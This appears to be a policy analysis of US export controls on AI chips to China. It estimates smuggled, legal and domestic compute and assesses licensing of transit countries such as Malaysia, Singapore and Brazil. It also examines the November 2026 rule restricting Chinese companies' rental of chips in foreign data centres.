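ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China around the end of 2025. Smuggled chips made up about a third of that total, domestic chips 45% and legal purchases 23%. The smuggled share would be about 18% at the low end of the smuggling range and 54% at the high end.

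Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS, compared with about 140,000 smuggled chips. But those H20s supplied only about 150,000 H100-equivalents, so legal sales and smuggling brought in similar amounts of raw computing power. Raw computing power is an incomplete measure, though, because the H20's fast memory makes it very good at running finished models, while it is poor at training new ones.

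The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. China's 2 million is about 10% of that total, and the smuggled chips alone are about 3% of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. A later Epoch AI count, based on customs records since 2022, finds that about 10% of AI computing power ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

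Chips that arrived in 2024 and 2025 also matter less each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, three times the median estimate of the total smuggled into China in two years.

### China's computing power without controls

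Judging the policy requires comparing these 2 million H100-equivalents with the number China would have had without U.S. export controls. Nobody can observe that number, but two simple calculations give a plausible range.

A cautious estimate of what China would have had without export controls assumes the same spending, but on H100s instead of H20s. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of H100s in two of the smuggling cases, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. China would then have had 500,000 more H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 million in all.

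The other calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have kept their old share of Nvidia's sales. China once supplied as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Fortune (2024) reported that the share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024. Without Google's and Huawei's chips, the world total is about 15 million H100-equivalents. A 20% to 25% share of that would be 3 to 3.75 million, and adding Chinese-made chips would bring China's total to between 3.9 and 4.7 million.

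| Case | China's computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated actual level, with median smuggling | About 2.0 million | 10% |
| No controls, same spending | About 2.5 million | 13% |
| No controls, China keeps its old share of Nvidia's sales | 3.9 to 4.7 million | 20% to 23% |

On these figures, China has between about two-fifths and four-fifths of the computing power it would have had without export controls. The higher estimate of what it would have had is probably too high. The 15 million includes some Amazon and AMD chips, and Chinese chipmakers would have sold less if their customers could have bought from Nvidia. Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. The six leading ones earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Beijing might also have restricted purchases anyway, as it did with the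 H20 in 2025. The lower estimate, however, does not account for the likelihood that Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

The effect should grow as the world total grows. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that, from chips produced in 2026, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China if there were no exports and no smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales. Even the lowest estimate for a complete ban is about three times the highest for unlimited sales. The institute favours strict controls, and neither case describes what happened, since Washington has allowed limited H200 sales and smuggling hasn't stopped.

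### Do the controls leak but bind, or do they fail?

The best argument that the controls still limit Chinese companies is that smugglers supply far fewer chips than those companies want. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be 8% of the world total, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. CNAS called for much tougher enforcement, yet concluded that the controls "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". It quotes the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

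Prices partly support the view that restricted chips are hard to get in China. If they were easy to get, dealers could not charge much more than the manufacturer does. One broker on Epoch AI's list sold $50 million worth of servers for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. But CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers often got them within weeks. The controls evidently raised prices a lot for some Chinese buyers and very little for others.

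The argument that the controls fail depends on where the chips go. One well-equipped company can train a strong model, so a country doesn't need a tenth of the world's computing power to do it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025, and about five times the 128,000 H100-equivalents that Corvino estimates all of China uses for training. Smuggled chips are mostly the powerful kind suited to training, so in principle they could have supplied everything China uses for it.

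Many smuggled chips may be hard to use in large clusters, because dealers often sell a few hundred at a time to scattered buyers and, as ChinaTalk notes, Nvidia will not service large clusters of smuggled chips. The case for concern is stronger for the military uses that BIS first gave as its reason for the controls, since a weapons laboratory may need only dozens of chips. Most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips in C4ADS's records have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

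Smugglers also seem to have responded quickly when the United States blocked legal sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the next three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had averaged roughly that much computing power per quarter. The H20s were better suited to running finished models, and some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, but the block clearly took away less computing power than the lost sales suggest. None of these figures includes chips rented abroad. King (2026) suggests in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that these could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power.

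Others, including Brookings (2025), consider the controls a failure because they push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang has also said that the policy "has already largely backfired" (Shilov, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that smuggling defeats the controls, because a Chinese company that can easily get Nvidia chips has little reason to switch to Huawei's.

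*Jensen says Nvidia’s China AI GPU market share has plummeted* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% to zero. That claim also leaves out smuggled chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, Nvidia's chips, legal and smuggled together, still supplied more than half of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

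## Does requiring licences for transit countries reduce diversion?

Estimates of the computing power China has lost cover all the controls together. Most of that loss must come from the ban on sales to China, because without it Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia and nobody would need to smuggle chips. Requiring a licence for sales to Malaysia helps only if it stops chips that would otherwise be diverted through Malaysia.

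Diversion is illegal whether or not sales to transit countries require a licence. Prosecutors say Super Micro's associates broke the ban when they sent servers to China through a South-east Asian company in 2025, although the sale to that company needed no licence. A licence requirement would have let officials examine the company before delivery and refuse the sale.

The effect on smuggling is roughly the product of three shares:

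reduction = share of smuggled chips that pass through the newly licensed countries × share of those sales that officials refuse or deter × share that smugglers cannot send another way

With invented shares of 70%, 60% and 50%, smuggling would fall by 21%. If smugglers could reroute 90% of the blocked chips instead of 50%, it would fall by only about 4%. Nobody seems to have measured any of the three shares, so the evidence comes from comparing countries and from what happened when rules changed.

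### Countries that have needed licences since 2023

BIS extended licensing beyond China in October 2023 because it had seen Chinese entities using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The extension covered 43 countries by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But BIS used country groups it had drawn up for other purposes. The United Arab Emirates was in one because of missile technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the relevant groups, so for another three years most buyers there could get chips without a licence.

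The comparison is somewhat fairer because BIS did not pick countries for their record of chip smuggling. If it had, the licensed countries would have looked worse from the start.

| Country | Licence needed for most buyers | Reported diversion | Other things that could explain the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Since November 2023 | None of the best-known cases | Large approvals came only in November 2025 |
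| Vietnam | Since November 2023 | Some of the shipments that C4ADS traced | Land border with China |
| Malaysia | Since November 2026 | Earthmade, Gigabyte's rack, customs seizures | Large electronics trade; close attention from investigators |
| Singapore | Since November 2026 | Fraud charges over false end users | Regional trading hub; base of Megaspeed |
| Thailand | Since November 2026 | US charges over a route through Malaysia and Thailand | Large electronics trade |
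| Indonesia | Since November 2026 | Racks without chips at a Megaspeed subsidiary | Police were already looking at Megaspeed |
| Brazil | Since November 2026 | None of the best-known cases | Far from China |

The big cases cluster in countries where sellers needed no licence, but those countries also had far more chips, which could explain the pattern. They regularly ranked among the ten largest importers, while the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where sellers did need licences, didn't receive their largest approvals until late 2025. At the price of Megaspeed's November 2025 imports, about $45,000 a chip, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 were worth about $1.6 billion. Megaspeed and its affiliates alone had imported about three times that value. If 5% of chips were diverted from every country regardless of licensing rules, a country that imported 100,000 would lose 5,000 and one that imported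 10,000 would lose 500.

The late approvals also make it hard to say why licensing worked, if it did. A requirement that keeps nearly all chips out of a country also keeps out those that would have been diverted. BIS could achieve the same reduction by refusing every application, so the reduction is weak evidence that officials can tell a front company from an honest buyer.

Vietnam is a better comparison with Malaysia than the Gulf is, since it is close to China and has a large electronics industry. C4ADS found diverted shipments there too, so licensing did not close the route. But the shipments it traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were together worth less than a tenth of the value in Hsu's Gatekeeper case, and some may have moved before the requirement began.

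Uneven scrutiny also distorts the comparison. Malaysian, Singaporean, Indonesian and American authorities have looked into Megaspeed's network, and journalists have gone through its trade records. A network of the same size in the Gulf would probably attract attention eventually, but might not have done so yet.

### Do smugglers change routes?

After BIS tightened the controls on China in the early 2020s, sales there fell and South-east Asian countries rose rapidly up the list of importers, according to National Law Review. The article gives no figures, and it attributes much of the South-east Asian demand to data centres built to rent computing power to Chinese customers, which seemed lawful at the time.

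The Gatekeeper case is better evidence that smugglers avoid licences. Intermediaries allegedly named customers in the United States or in countries where no licence was required. If prosecutors are right, the requirement influenced which country they wrote on the form but didn't stop the chips from leaving. Changing a false destination takes a smuggler almost no effort, whereas moving a warehouse, staff and a cooperative freight company from Johor to another country takes time. Licensing should therefore work better against networks that depend on local premises than against those that need only a name and address.

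There isn't yet good evidence that smugglers move to another transit country when one tightens its rules. The November 2026 requirement is too new to provide any. According to A&O Shearman, shipments already on their way when it took effect can still arrive under the old rules for 30 days, until 19 December. Malaysia's own rules have been in force longer.

### Malaysia's permits

Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or transits high-performance American AI chips from or through Malaysia has needed a permit. Malaysia does not require a permit to import the chips, as its trade ministry confirmed in The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, but the United States controls those shipments through its own export licences.

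Exit permits let a government screen exporters who apply for them, but smugglers don't apply, so customs officers have to catch them. In October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped a mislabelled shipment of 30 servers worth about $12.1 million, according to Outlook India. Officials linked it to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted operations, one of which ended with the seizure of 72 servers in June.

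At October's price, the 102 servers from the two seizures would be worth about $41 million, roughly 1% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the periods differ and much of the gap may have legitimate explanations. The seizures show that smugglers were still using Malaysia more than a year after the permit rule began.

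The Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai supports the same conclusion, because the company sent it to its Malaysian customer after the rule took effect. If the rack reached Malaysia, it must have left either illegally or with a permit, and it is hard to believe that it had a permit.

The permit rule still helps customs. Officers could already act against a false declaration, but since July 2025 it has also been an offence to move the chips without a permit, even if they are declared honestly. This matters for goods passing through a free trade zone, where the owner may claim that they never properly entered the country.

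In April 2025, three months before the permit rule, Malaysian police began investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia AI chips under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export control law. The trade ministry leads the investigation, and The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank and the tax authority are involved. These agencies could trace payments, which were a better clue than the shipping papers in the Earthmade case. Nineteen months later, the home minister would say only that the investigation was very complex. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, is still under investigation, and the trade ministry said in November 2026 that it "has never been cleared".

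Malaysia's planned disclosure rule would fill some of the gaps left by the permits. Data centres would have to report their power use as well as their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts when busy, so 100 such servers should use about a megawatt. The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case would have used almost nothing. Inspectors could use low power readings to choose which sites to visit, though these would not prove diversion, because honest operators sometimes wait months for customers or cooling.

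### Singapore's position

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. Reselling a server to China against American rules is therefore not in itself a crime there, but lying about it can be, so police have brought fraud charges over falsely declared end users. The Korea Times reports that the authorities also suspect that servers declared for export to Malaysia went elsewhere.

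Singapore's prosecutions over false end-user claims help the United States because nearly every known diversion scheme needed a false end user. Singaporean prosecutors also have access to people and records that American investigators would struggle to reach.

But fraud is harder to prove if the supplier's own managers know where the servers are going, as prosecutors allege of two people at Super Micro, though the buyer may still have deceived the supplier's compliance staff. And a Singaporean company that made no promises to its supplier might resell openly without breaking Singaporean law.

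American licensing makes the Singaporean approach somewhat stronger. Applicants must state who will use the chips and for what. A front company therefore has to tell more lies, in more detail, than when it could sign a one-page promise, and each lie is potential evidence.

### The disputed year before May 2026

Between May 2025 and May 2026, some sellers believed that a licence requirement had lapsed, which created something like the opposite experiment. The requirement had covered Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries outside China since November 2023.

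National Law Review traces the confusion to January 2025, when BIS moved the requirement for some chips to another section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, some sellers concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS maintains that the pause never applied to the older requirement, and the lawyers cited in Liu (2026), *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, regard the May 2026 guidance as a clarification rather than a new restriction.

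*美潛在管制漏洞 中企或合法取得輝達Blackwell晶片*, a Taiwanese summary by 魏 of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a fierce argument within the US government over whether Chinese companies had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips legally. BIS had twice tried to write a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and dropped both attempts. A BIS official insisted that there had been no gap in the controls, but the government was looking into whether companies had used the alleged gap to supply Chinese firms from Singapore and Malaysia.

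BIS published its guidance two days after the date on an anonymous paper claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) cites one chip industry source who put the number of chips exported in the period in the hundreds of thousands. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

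If the number was 200,000 and all were Blackwell B200s, they would amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, around three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would suggest the licence requirement had been holding back many Chinese companies that were unwilling to smuggle but would buy once they thought the law allowed it.

But the number comes from one unnamed person. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because BIS had already imposed the requirement on it by letter. That letter may not have bound the server makers that buy Nvidia's chips. Washington also blocked the H20 in April 2025, so Chinese demand for chips abroad would probably have risen that year anyway.

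The episode is a better test of licensing Chinese-owned buyers than of licensing transit countries. A Malaysian-owned data centre needed no licence until November 2026, about six months after the disputed year ended, and the argument in Washington gave a smuggler using a Malaysian front company no reason to act differently.

The guidance did not undo any sales that had taken place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated in June, confirmed that the licence requirement also covers servers containing the chips.

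### The five countries added in November 2026

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer wants the chips for. BIS justifies the requirement by saying that diversion from these countries is an unacceptable risk, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence.

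The evidence about the four Asian countries is mostly public. In Hindustan Times, Fedasiuk calls them hubs for computing power that is either on its way to China or rented by Chinese AI companies. He mentions the White House's statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. But that is a case of renting, which the new remote-access control covers everywhere. The case justifies licensing every server sent to Thailand only if officials doubt that data centres will report their customers honestly.

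The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres to an Indonesian telecoms company, which bought them for about $100 million after securing a Shanghai start-up as the customer. The newspaper found no evidence that the deal, in Jakarta, broke American law. A similar sale would now need a licence, so officials could ask about the customer before the servers shipped.

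The case for requiring licences for Brazil is weaker. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the American government cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, but did not accuse the country of deliberately diverting chips. Sales to Huawei's Brazilian business already needed a licence because of who owns it. The new requirement could catch front companies, which may be easier to hide in Brazil because of its looser disclosure rules, but nobody has publicised a large case there. Igor Lucena, a Brazilian economist quoted in Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, thinks the listing reflects American annoyance at Brazil's regulation of big technology companies. That is plausible, though he offers no direct evidence.

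The list also seems to have changed late. An earlier press report included Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). BIS now reviews Brazilian applications case by case, while those from Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which both border China, start with a presumption of approval. Treating Brazil more strictly than Kazakhstan would be odd if the risk of diversion were the only consideration.

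### American buyers and threatened governments

The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States saves BIS a lot of work, because American firms buy most exported chips. It is sensible for Microsoft or Amazon but riskier for small firms, because a smuggler can also set up an American company. Earthmade, whose owner has not been convicted, was based near Los Angeles. On a plain reading of the exemption, a similar company could receive servers at its own site in Johor with only a monthly report. ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, objects to the exemption because local companies must wait for permission while their American competitors do not.

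The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. The summary of the rule gives no test for what counts as tolerating evasion, so it is unclear whether Singapore's refusal to enforce American controls could count against it.

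The threat of a licence requirement could reduce diversion more than the licences themselves, because it could prompt host governments to act, and they can search warehouses and question residents in ways BIS cannot. But a government that expects to be punished for smuggling on its territory has less reason to announce seizures, and Malaysia's announcements are among the better public evidence about how the trade works.

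### Can BIS process the applications?

Licensing will reduce diversion only if officials examine buyers closely, and BIS already has a backlog and few officers abroad. Bureaucracy Times questions whether extra licensing would achieve more than better enforcement of existing controls.

Suppose BIS received 500 applications a year for the five countries, a figure made up for illustration, and wanted to visit every buyer before deciding. Its officers would have to make about a third more checks than the 1,400 they made in fiscal 2024. Without those visits, officials would have to judge a Malaysian front company mainly by documents the company had supplied, as Super Micro's compliance staff did. They could refuse doubtful applications, which would also shut out small, honest firms with short records, or approve those that look complete, which could let well-prepared smugglers through.

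## Can licensing stop Chinese companies renting the chips abroad?

Requiring a licence to ship servers to Malaysia does little to stop a Chinese company from using them remotely. The company can rent the chips, send its data and programs to Johor over the internet, and download the trained model. The chips stay in Malaysia, so customs officers have nothing to find, and until November 2026 the data centre's owner generally did not need permission from BIS.

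### Why renting fell outside the rules

Officials wrote the EAR for goods, software and technology that pass from one place or person to another. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

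Chinese companies turned to data centres abroad once they could no longer buy the best chips. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* (Jacobs) cites Financial Times reporting that both companies were training their latest language models in Singapore, Malaysia and nearby countries, in data centres that non-Chinese operators owned and ran. The shift sped up after April 2025, when Washington blocked sales of the H20 to China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans.

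The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power under construction in South-east Asia on contracts of five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

BIS discouraged some of this in May 2025, when it said that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese firms was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The seller then had to look into the deal but could go ahead if the model was an ordinary chatbot.

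Meanwhile, BIS was holding up purchases of similar chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision. Renting let them lawfully use chips they could not get a licence to own.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

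Cloud companies do not publish lists of their Chinese customers, so every estimate of how many chips those customers rent is indirect. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips set aside for the leading American AI developers left about 9 million for rent worldwide. Chinese companies must rent fewer than that, probably far fewer, because everyone else rents from the same pool.

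Other estimates try to count the Chinese share directly:

| Estimate | Rented by Chinese companies (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1.03 million | 37% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20% of the total; a third of what can train the most advanced models |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | About 1 million | 22% |
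| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | About 2.8 million | 32% |

The Institute for Progress figures come from *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, published by the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute was still urging Washington to restrict cloud access when it published the figures, so the 2027 forecast probably assumes no new control. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share fell between April and November at least partly because ChinaTalk built a new model, so the fall does not mean that Chinese companies began renting less.

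The estimates agree on roughly a million, though they may share some data. Site-level evidence makes that figure plausible. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI data, counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne and the third to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital.

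### Section 744.24, step by step

The November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. It requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted users access to more than 12 million TPP. The section covers data centres in any foreign country, and weaker controlled chips as well as the top class. Licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. ChinaTalk points out that BIS has not said what factors it will weigh.

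BIS adds up the access that all restricted users have at a data centre, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each count the same as one customer with 1,000. It also adds up access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. An operator with one computing pool spread over Johor and Jakarta therefore cannot keep a Chinese customer under the limit by splitting the customer's chips between the two cities.

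The EAR's usual knowledge standard applies, and a seller relies on the data centre's customer checks to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. The checks must cover both who owns each customer and who controls it. BIS added the check on control to deal with "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder may not be a restricted user, but the data centre must still identify the shareholder.

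The data centre must also consider what its customers do for Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts access by a non-Chinese customer that trains, or helps train, models for a Chinese company, or that provides models to one. Providing models is the broadest of these categories. A Singaporean developer that rents 2,000 chips in Johor and supplies its finished model to a bank in Shanghai seems to be covered if the seller has reason to know about the bank.

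If chips are put to a restricted use after delivery, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, so whoever has them needs a licence even if they had no part in importing them.

Operators that miss the 17 February 2027 deadline for licensing existing arrangements "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. So it is unclear whether missing the deadline breaks the law or only puts the operator's next delivery at risk.

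On a plain reading of § 744.24, the seller needs a licence for any controlled chips going to a data centre that already supplies restricted users above the threshold, even if the new chips are for other customers. If a Frankfurt operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the next server it buys for a German customer could need BIS's approval.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers only tools that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS excludes anything that generates new content.

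The text of § 744.24 does not cover chips in US data centres, because they have not left the country. So a Chinese company can still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under that section, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

### What 12 million TPP can do

At the H100's unrounded score of 15,832, the threshold works out at 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips, or 95 servers. The number is smaller for newer chips, as National Law Review's figures show:

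| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in GB300 racks of 72 chips, the type that G42 and Megaspeed bought. Three racks total about 11.7 million TPP and four about 15.6 million. A data centre can therefore rent three racks to Chinese customers without a licence, but needs one to rent them four.

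A cluster of this size can adapt an existing open model to a new purpose, train small models, or run a finished model for many users, but it is poorly suited to training a leading model from scratch. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second, so 758 of them could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Training runs never reach peak speed. Assuming the cluster ran at 40% of its peak, it would perform about 7.8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This cluster would need about 13 months to perform that many.

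ChinaTalk considers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips useful for frontier training, and BIS has set its limit well below that. ChinaTalk sees the lower limit as an advantage because it also covers large deployments of finished models, including models that Chinese companies have copied or stolen. But BIS will also have to review fairly small customers. It expects about a hundred more applications a year, which is few compared with the 30,500 it processed in 2025, but most will be difficult.

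### What an operator can find out

A data centre operator can learn a customer's registered name, its owners, who signs the contract and who pays the bills. It can measure how much power the servers draw and how much data goes in and out. But unless it also manages the software, it can't tell from this what the customer is computing or for whom, and colocation operators know even less.

Intermediaries are therefore the weak point. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese client, the data centre operator deals only with the Singaporean company. The operator can contractually require the company to name its clients, but a company set up to hide a client will lie. Megaspeed, which planned some of its capacity around an Alibaba subsidiary, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge, the owner of one of the three large Johor sites.

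The recommender exception is even harder to check. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance needs chips for its recommendation systems, but it can use the same chips to train language models, so a report to BIS that was accurate when filed could be wrong two months later. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that a broad reading of the exception would create a huge loophole.

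Measuring use is simpler in one respect, because TPP describes the chips a customer can access, not the work done on them. But on a plain reading, a Chinese company can use 700 H100s every hour of the year, about 6.1 million chip-hours, without its provider needing a licence, while the provider does need one if another company reserves 800 H100s for a single day, or 19,200 chip-hours. Cloud companies that share thousands of chips among customers from minute to minute will also want to know whether BIS counts peak or average access. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how it adds up access.

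### Splitting contracts

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. Ten such contracts would give it about 7,500 H100s without a licence. Each operator would see only its own share and, unless it knew about the other contracts, would have nothing to report.

Renting separate clusters would work well enough for running finished models, since each cluster can serve different users. It would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. If the customer connected the sites with its own software, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but the operators might never know about the connection.

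Chinese companies also cannot hide rentals on the present scale by splitting them among small data centres. To keep 1.2 million H100-equivalents under the limit, they would need about 1,600 unconnected data centres with no more than 757 H100s each. A hundred such operators would supply about 6% of what these companies now rent. Concentration helps BIS, because its officers can visit the three sites in Johor that hold most of the known capacity.

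### Operators with no American presence

BIS claims authority over a foreign operator because the chips remain subject to American rules wherever they are. But it cannot easily collect a fine from a Malaysian company with no American staff, assets or bank accounts. Its practical power is to restrict future supply by putting the company on the Entity List or refusing to license its next order.

That threat works on an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips, but it is weaker against one with a full building and a six-year contract. That operator could keep its Chinese tenant, lose access to new Nvidia chips, and collect rent until the old ones wore out or became obsolete. Its lenders and investors might not allow this. Bridge has an American owner, and Oracle, an American company, had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after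 officials raised concerns.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks delays China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. How much the rule blocks depends on how much it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks.

Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented capacity, BIS refuses 80% of that, and a quarter of the refused capacity reaches Chinese users anyway. The rule would stop 57% of rented capacity, and the delay would be about six months. If BIS refused only 50%, and half of the refused capacity reached Chinese users anyway, the rule would stop 24%, and the delay would be two to three months. These shares are invented, and ChinaTalk says the largest unknown in its results is how far the rule will reach in practice. The delay also measures only computing power, and Chinese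 models can catch up in quality by other means.

Much depends on whether the Commerce Department is willing to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for it. WilmerHale reads the unusual decision to credit those two bodies as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule at all.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had acted as though it needed a new law by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the Commerce Department control access to restricted technology through the cloud. The House passed a version in 2024 and passed it again in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not acted, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

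WilmerHale doubts whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without that law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over items, but cloud computing is a service, and one foreign company often provides it to another.

BIS answers that it is controlling the hardware, and calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. This is convincing for new shipments. A server going from Taiwan to Johor is plainly a re-export, and BIS has long refused licences because of what a buyer would do with the goods. The 2018 Act also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so BIS can regulate such a change even if the chips do not move.

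The harder case is a server that stays in place under the same owner but is rented to a new customer. If the data centre is the end user and renting out computers is the end use, its operator can say that neither has changed. BIS has to argue that renting to a Chinese company is a different end use from renting to a Malaysian one. A court might accept that, but the 2009 advice makes it harder to argue.

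A challenger would also struggle to get a court to rule on the question. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the law normally used to sue federal agencies, which leaves narrower claims, such as that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Passing the bill would settle most of these legal questions for future rentals.

### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS has also said that some rentals were already illegal before November 2026. Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence to supply the chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS says in its explanation of the new rule that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to such a company. It says the control also covered chips delivered to someone else if the Chinese company was the real buyer, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's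 computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

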